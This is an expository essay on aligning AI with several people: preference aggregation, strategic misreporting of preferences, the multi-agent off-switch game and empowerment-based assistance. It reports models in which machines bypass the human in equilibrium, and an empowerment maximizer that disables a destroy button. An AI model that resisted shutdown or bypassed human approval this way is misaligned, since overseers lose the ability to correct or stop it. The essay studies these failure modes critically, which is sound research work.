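A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for someone else. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when people have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric proof. A robot can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, and every point on its outer edge maximizes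 some weighted sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Since rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change her choices, "equal weights" has no meaning until someone puts the two people's utilities on a common scale. Russell's slides mention a related worry, Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", who gain so much more utility from everything than other people do that a robot maximizing the sum would give them everything.

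Harsanyi's result also requires the people to share the same beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities produce this policy. The robot would always give the cake to Bob if Alice's weight were below one third, always give it to Alice if her weight were above two thirds, and always split it in between.

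Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, derive the rule that replaces fixed weights. After observing $o$, the robot maximizes

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o],$$

where $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two people gave to that observation beforehand. The robot judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice ends up with nine times Bob's weight and gets all of it. If they had been only 60 percent sure of their predictions, the ratio would be three to two and the robot would still split the cake.

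Desai and colleagues compared this to settling a bet and simulated it on a grid. One person believed the robot's moves always succeeded and wanted it to reach goal 1. The other believed they failed a fifth of the time and wanted it to reach goal 2. When moves always succeeded, the robot headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes had raised the first person's relative weight about sixfold. When moves could fail, a single failure reduced the first person's weight to zero, because she had considered failure impossible.

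This penalizes overconfidence harshly. If she then tried to switch the robot off, it would have no reason to obey for her sake, however much she stood to lose. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees that they are losing the bet may want to end the cooperation. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would accept such a policy in the first place, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The robot also has to know each person's beliefs in more detail than most people could give.

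### Why people would exaggerate

Another reviewer liked the rule because it discourages people from misstating their beliefs, since worse predictions reduce their weight. But people can still gain by misstating their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximizes the sum of several people's payoffs while each person cares only about their own. The people and the robot no longer share a payoff, so people no longer want the robot to learn their true preferences.

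For example, a robot might watch Alice and Bob set a thermostat and then keep the room at the average of their settings. Alice likes 19 degrees and Bob likes 23. If both are honest, the robot chooses 21. If Bob sets 27 instead, the average is 23, which is what he wants. Alice can respond by setting 11, which brings the average back to 19. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, Alice ends up at 10 and Bob at 30, so the room stays at 20 and the robot has learned little more than that Bob likes it warmer than Alice does.

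The most common methods of inverse reinforcement learning have the same weakness. If the robot pools everyone's demonstrations, it infers a reward function whose optimal behaviour matches their average features, such as how much time they spend in each kind of place. In a later version of the paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a person can quickly compute how to bias this average. With $N$ people, she gets her demonstration as close as possible to $N$ times her own ideal minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. For Bob, that is 2 × 23 − 19 = 27.

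Changing how the robot combines demonstrations can't solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues treat each demonstration as a vote, which lets them apply results about voting to robots. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a deterministic voting procedure gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. The robot can also remove the reason to lie by choosing a person at random and doing what they want, but then it never looks for a compromise.

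### Demonstrations that have consequences

"Multi-Principal Assistance Games" gets around Gibbard's theorem by having the robot learn from behaviour that matters to people in its own right, such as their ordinary work. It calls such a mechanism "collegial". Suppose three people each cook their own lunch, and a robot then cooks everyone's dinner, making whichever dish was most common at lunch and choosing at random if there is a tie. Alice values the three possible dishes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two people cook her second and third choices, cooking her favourite leads to a three-way tie, and dinner is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she cooks her second choice instead, that dish wins and dinner is worth 0.4. She gains about 0.07 at dinner but loses 0.1 at lunch, so if the two meals matter equally to her, she does better to cook her favourite.

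In general, let $\lambda$ be how much her own demonstration matters to her compared with what the robot does afterwards. If the robot's behaviour can be worth at most $M$ to her and at least 0, and every dishonest demonstration costs her at least $\gamma$, then lying never pays when $\lambda > M/\gamma$. (The paper defines $M$ as the largest reward for a single step. In a longer task the robot's behaviour can be worth more than that, so the bound has to be higher.)

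A smaller $\lambda$ can still help. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in a vote like this one, lying could sometimes benefit people with a third of all possible utilities if only dinner matters, and people with a ninth of them if lunch matters equally. They also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist remarks within a day. They think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for such remarks.

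The more a robot does for people after watching them, the more this condition matters and the harder it is to meet, because $\lambda$ becomes smaller. If a robot served a whole city for years, almost any demonstration would be trivial compared with that work. In the paper's grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 100.

Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. If one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second dish has the highest total, but neither person would make it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot let people choose repeatedly and carry out a given choice only the first time that person makes it. People then choose dishes in order of preference, because they want the better ones sooner. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds this method's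 expected total by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m\log m}$ with $m$ options. For ten dishes this is about 4.8, times an unspecified constant. The July version also assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, which fixes how one person's utilities compare with another's without justifying the comparison.

### Whose preferences count?

Russell wants machines to take everyone's preferences into account, but not always at full weight. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says of someone whose religion requires killing you that "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time". In his slides, he proposes to "zero out" what he calls negative altruism, which covers sadism as well as pride and envy. Suppose a robot's action would reduce Alice's utility by 3 and raise Bob's by 5, only because he enjoys her being hurt. Simply adding these gives +2, which favors the action.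 With Bob's enjoyment set to zero, the total is −3, so the robot doesn't act.

Hardly anyone would object to ignoring sadism, but envy is harder because the robot has to infer people's motives from their behaviour. An employee who opposes a colleague's bonus may be envious or may think the bonus unfair, and she would vote the same way either way. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so observing more of her votes won't reveal her motive. If the robot guesses envy, it gives her objection no weight, and it would also ignore her if she pressed the off switch for the same reason. The rule therefore gives the robot a new reason to ignore people, and the robot can easily misjudge when it applies.

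The designers also have to supply the rule, since people's preferences can't determine which preferences to exclude unless the robot already knows whose to count. Every method of combining preferences, including equal weights, involves some moral choice, so satisfying human preferences can't be the whole of the machine's objective. Russell treats the matter as unsettled. His open problems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* include malicious people, comparisons between people, and goods that people value for their status. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that a machine serving several people should maximize their aggregate preferences at all.

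### Do machines that defer alone also defer together?

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) keeps a single human and adds a second machine. Each machine can act, wait or switch itself off, and both choose simultaneously. Everyone receives $u_1$ if only the first machine acts, $u_2$ if only the second acts, and some function $f(u_1, u_2)$ if both act. The machines may have different beliefs about these payoffs. The human knows the true values and decides for any machine that waits, but makes Boltzmann errors.

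A machine defers individually if waiting is at least as good for it as any other option when the other machine is off. The two machines defer as a group if two conditions hold. First, both machines waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every equilibrium without random choices, waiting must be at least as good for each machine as the action it takes in that equilibrium.

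In the paper's example, each machine controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm divides its budget and earns $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each machine's belief about its own campaign is a bell curve with mean 0.48 and variance 1, and its belief about the other's is a bell curve with mean −0.48 and the same variance. The human's noise level $\beta$ is 1. The table gives the expected payoff under machine 1's beliefs, then under machine 2's.

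| | Machine 2 acts | Machine 2 waits | Machine 2 is off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Machine 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Machine 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each machine would wait if the other were off, because it would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if both are waiting, machine 1 can gain 0.02 by acting, because this stops the human from running only the other campaign, which machine 1 expects to lose money. Machine 2 then does better by acting too. Both machines bypass the human in the only equilibrium, although each would expect more if both waited.

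Agrawal and colleagues explain this by how much a machine's action changes the payoff. If machine 2 acts, machine 1's action changes the payoff by $z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$, and machine 1 defers only if a single machine with the same belief about its payoff would defer. In the example, $z = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$, with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With that variance, machine 1 defers only if the mean is at most 0.16. Splitting the budget reduces the variance more than the mean, so machine 1 is too confident to defer.

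If the payoffs add up, $z$ equals $u_1$ and the other machine makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the group then defers if and only if each machine defers individually, and that this holds for any number of machines. If the payoffs don't simply add up, deference by each machine doesn't guarantee deference by the group. For instance, if running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, a machine with a mean of 0.4 behaves as if the mean were 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5 for a variance of 1.

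They call the additive result "knife-edge", which is fair for a guarantee that must cover all beliefs. That fragility is less worrying for a particular pair of machines, because a machine with a mean of 0.1 would still wait after the same shift. The failure also depends on human error. A rational human who knows the true values picks the best available combination, so waiting is never worse for either machine, whatever $f$ is and however much the machines disagree. In the advertising example, a penalty of 0.1 for acting without permission would make waiting best for each machine, whatever the other did.

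The model leaves out communication and assumes that the machines know each other's beliefs. It also has them move at the same time, and changing this can change the outcome. If machine 1 chose first and machine 2 could see its choice, machine 1 would wait, because machine 2 would then wait too. If machine 2 chose first, both would still bypass the human. Agrawal and colleagues leave games with several humans for later work and expect them to be even harder.

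## Can a machine assist people without inferring their reward function?

Many of the difficulties so far arise because the machine has to work out what people prefer and then maximize it. Some researchers therefore propose other aims for the machine, such as following norms suited to its role or increasing what people are able to do, whatever they happen to want.

### Norms in place of preferences

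*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, disputes four claims that most alignment research takes for granted:

1. People roughly maximize a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
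4. A system is aligned with several people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Another objection to the first claim, besides human error and incomplete preferences, is that preferences come from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out why someone has them. Suppose an owner chooses the earlier flight because she has promised to be home for dinner. A robot that learns only that she preferred this flight can't tell what she would want if her hosts cancelled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the robot model how she judges each flight by each of her values, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then chooses.

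The second claim rests partly on arguments about exploitation. If someone prefers flight A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay €1 for each improvement, she can pay €3 and end up with the flight she started with. This is a good argument against circular preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that it rules out incomplete ones. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. They add that many utility functions would take far too long to maximize, and that even a machine that does nothing maximizes some utility function, so the theory predicts little by itself.

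Against the third claim, they argue that preferences change and depend on context, so a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to be a good assistant. Other systems should follow the norms of their own roles, which the people affected should negotiate. This replaces the fourth claim, since people can agree on how a system should behave without merging their preferences into one scale. Such a norm might require a travel assistant to ask before changing a customer's flight, even if it were 99 percent sure of the answer. The requirement would not depend on how much the answer was worth.

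A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Preferences in Russell's sense are over complete futures, so they can include keeping promises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions over whole histories can express such things, though these functions are hard to learn and compute. A good travel assistant still has to know which flight the customer wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. People negotiating norms will also disagree because they want different things, so someone still has to choose a procedure for settling the disagreement.

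Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that uncertainty about the utility function may prevent some dangerous incentives. Their alternative is a research agenda and doesn't yet include a theorem about shutdown. Role norms therefore seem more useful as limits on how a machine may serve someone's preferences than as a complete replacement for those preferences.

### Opening doors without knowing the destination

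The second proposal is easier to put into mathematics. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S').$$

$A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions and $S'$ is the resulting state. $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

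Suppose a person is locked in a room with four squares and can reliably reach any of them. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a machine unlocks a door to twelve more squares, she can reach sixteen, and her empowerment rises to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A machine rewarded for raising her empowerment is therefore rewarded for opening the door, even if it doesn't know where she is going. It isn't rewarded for carrying her to a square it picks, because her actions would then not affect where she ends up.

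*AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, trained assistants to increase a person's control over her environment without any information about her goal. It estimated this control by simulating random movements and measuring how widely their end points varied. This worked in simple environments but not in complicated ones.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method that scales better. They measure effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves instead of on the best she could do:

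$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $s^+$ is a state drawn at random from the future, with nearer states more likely. If a person turns left or right equally often and ends up in different places, her choice carries 1 bit of information about $s^+$. If she turns left nine times out of ten, it carries about 0.47 bits, and if she always turns left, it carries none. Someone with a fixed routine therefore scores low, even if she is free to change it.

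The method trains neural networks to make two predictions of future states, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second for the state the person later reaches. If knowing that she turned left makes that state four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits. The assistant learns by trial and error to act so that her choices affect which states she reaches.

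Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. They assume that the person makes Boltzmann errors with noise level $\beta$, that every state is reachable, and that her reward function is drawn evenly from a very broad class. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, her average reward $\mathcal{J}$ then satisfies

$$\mathcal{J} \ge e\,\beta\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

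The bound averages over all the reward functions the person might have had, so it may not hold for someone whose actual goal is unusual. It also depends on a model of human error, which the algorithm itself doesn't need.

The experiments tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A simulated cook trained by imitation played the role of the human. The table shows the average rewards in three kitchens.

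| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant built by Myers and colleagues did better than every alternative in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference assistant was a weak comparison, since it was hardly better than a random one in the first two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The results show that empowerment can help in a fairly complicated game, but they don't show that it generally works better than inferring rewards.

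### Finishing only the obvious code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then write something the programmer didn't intend. The researchers trained their assistant to finish predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

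Training starts with an existing program, cut off at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$. This threshold is about 80 percent in the simulations, where $\eta = 0.32$, and about 6 percent in the user study, where $\eta = 4$. The lower threshold allows much longer suggestions.

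Predictable actions add little to a person's empowerment, because an action can't carry more information about the future than it contains. If anyone could have predicted the next line of code, the programmer gains little influence by typing it herself. But an action that is hard to predict can also have little influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does.

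The training data were attempts by a language model, standing in for a human, to solve 4,138 programming problems. Testing also used a simulated programmer, on 554 new problems. The programmer's success rate with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best-known of the three assistant models, was more than double its rate with the strongest alternative.

Eighteen people then tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Fourteen (78 percent) said they would rather use the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the untrained version, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9). The empowering assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long.

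This evidence from real people is encouraging, though they still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions. The comparison also can't separate the effect of empowerment from the effect of training in general, because the other assistant had no extra training. Ellis and colleagues compared several trained assistants, but only with simulated programmers.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

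Mutual information doesn't refer to goals at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure how many goals a person could reach, and how reliably. For each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates the probability $V_g$ that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. A person with four possible goals, each of which she would reach half the time, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. The robot therefore prefers to give people fewer, reliable options over more options that often fail.

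In a small simulated grid, a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way.

The robot forms no beliefs about what anyone wants, but to calculate $V_g$ it needs a model of how a person would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham assume a mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice, and this assumption has a large effect on the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot can decide how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal. For $\zeta = 2$, the best number is about $e^{1/\beta} - 1$, where $\beta$ is the person's noise level. This gives 6 options for a noise level of 1/2 and 19 for a noise level of 1/3. If the robot assumes 1/3 and the truth is 1/2, it offers 19 options and the person picks the one she wants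 only 29 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it had offered 6.

A robot that doesn't have to infer the person's reward function therefore still faces half of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. It needs her planner, the rule that turns goals into behaviour, and to learn that rule from observation it would have to know what people were trying to do.

The same model of error gives the robot a reason to check orders. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.964, and asking a second time would lower it slightly. The robot also gains by committing to respond predictably to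 commands, because the person can reach more goals if she knows what each command does.

### Options that nobody wants

A machine that counts options also counts the ones a person doesn't care about. Suppose a robot has time to unlock only one of two doors off a hall. One leads to 15 offices and the other to a nursery where the owner's baby is crying. Counting the hall, unlocking the offices gives the owner 16 places to be, or 4 bits, while unlocking the nursery gives her 2, or 1 bit. The robot unlocks the offices, although anyone who had watched her run to the nursery door would know she wanted that one opened.

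People also often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximized the parents' empowerment might try to stop them from having the child.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest a compromise, in which the robot weights each goal by the probability that the person has it and updates these probabilities as it watches her. In the example, the robot would unlock the nursery once it gave that goal a higher probability than all the offices combined. If it became certain of her goal, it would act purely as her assistant. This fixes the example by bringing back inference, so the robot again needs a way to interpret her behaviour.

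### One person's power and another's

Increasing one person's power can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one user in a five-by-five grid with a bystander present. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

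The highest rate of disempowerment, 96 percent of layouts, came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. With the same ability, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other had already allowed for them. Their definition of disempowerment is broad, since it includes leaving a trapped bystander where she is when random moves might have freed her.

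They also tried maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where empowering only the user had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. But it significantly lowered the user's reward.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours those who have least. In the simplest version, a person with $W$ bits of power contributes $-2^{-W}$ to the total. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers her power from 1 bit to 0 and reduces the total by 0.5. Giving more power to one other person who also has 1 bit cannot make up for this, because it always adds less than 0.5. But raising two such people from 1 bit to 3 adds 0.75, so the robot would take away the first person's last choice to achieve it.

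### The off switch without a shared payoff

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply as stated to these machines, because their payoff isn't what the human values. If the earlier flight would give the owner more options that evening, a robot that values only her options rebooks without asking, whether or not she wants to arrive early, as did the robot with a large airline bonus for every change. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward function. A robot that is certain of this proxy can't learn from her refusal that its objective is wrong.

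A robot that doesn't infer a person's reward function may still have a reason to ask her before acting. If the robot values her power to reach different goals at every moment, letting her decide has value in itself. If she can choose between two flights, for example, she can reach goals that need either one. This reason is weaker when her decision would permanently reduce her power.

Suppose a shutdown button gives her 1 extra bit of power, and the robot's help is worth 2 bits to her in every round. The robot thinks there is a 10 percent chance she will press the button. If the button only pauses the robot for about three rounds, the expected loss is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 bits, which is less than the 1 bit the button gives her. If the button destroys the robot with 100 rounds left, the expected loss is 20 bits. A robot that simply added up her power over time would leave the pause button working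 and disable the button that destroys it.

Heitzig and Potham prove a similar result for their own objective. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or depend too heavily on its help. They aren't sure this is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power overall. But the robot judges this by its own measure of power and model of people, and an error in either might be the reason someone wants to destroy it.
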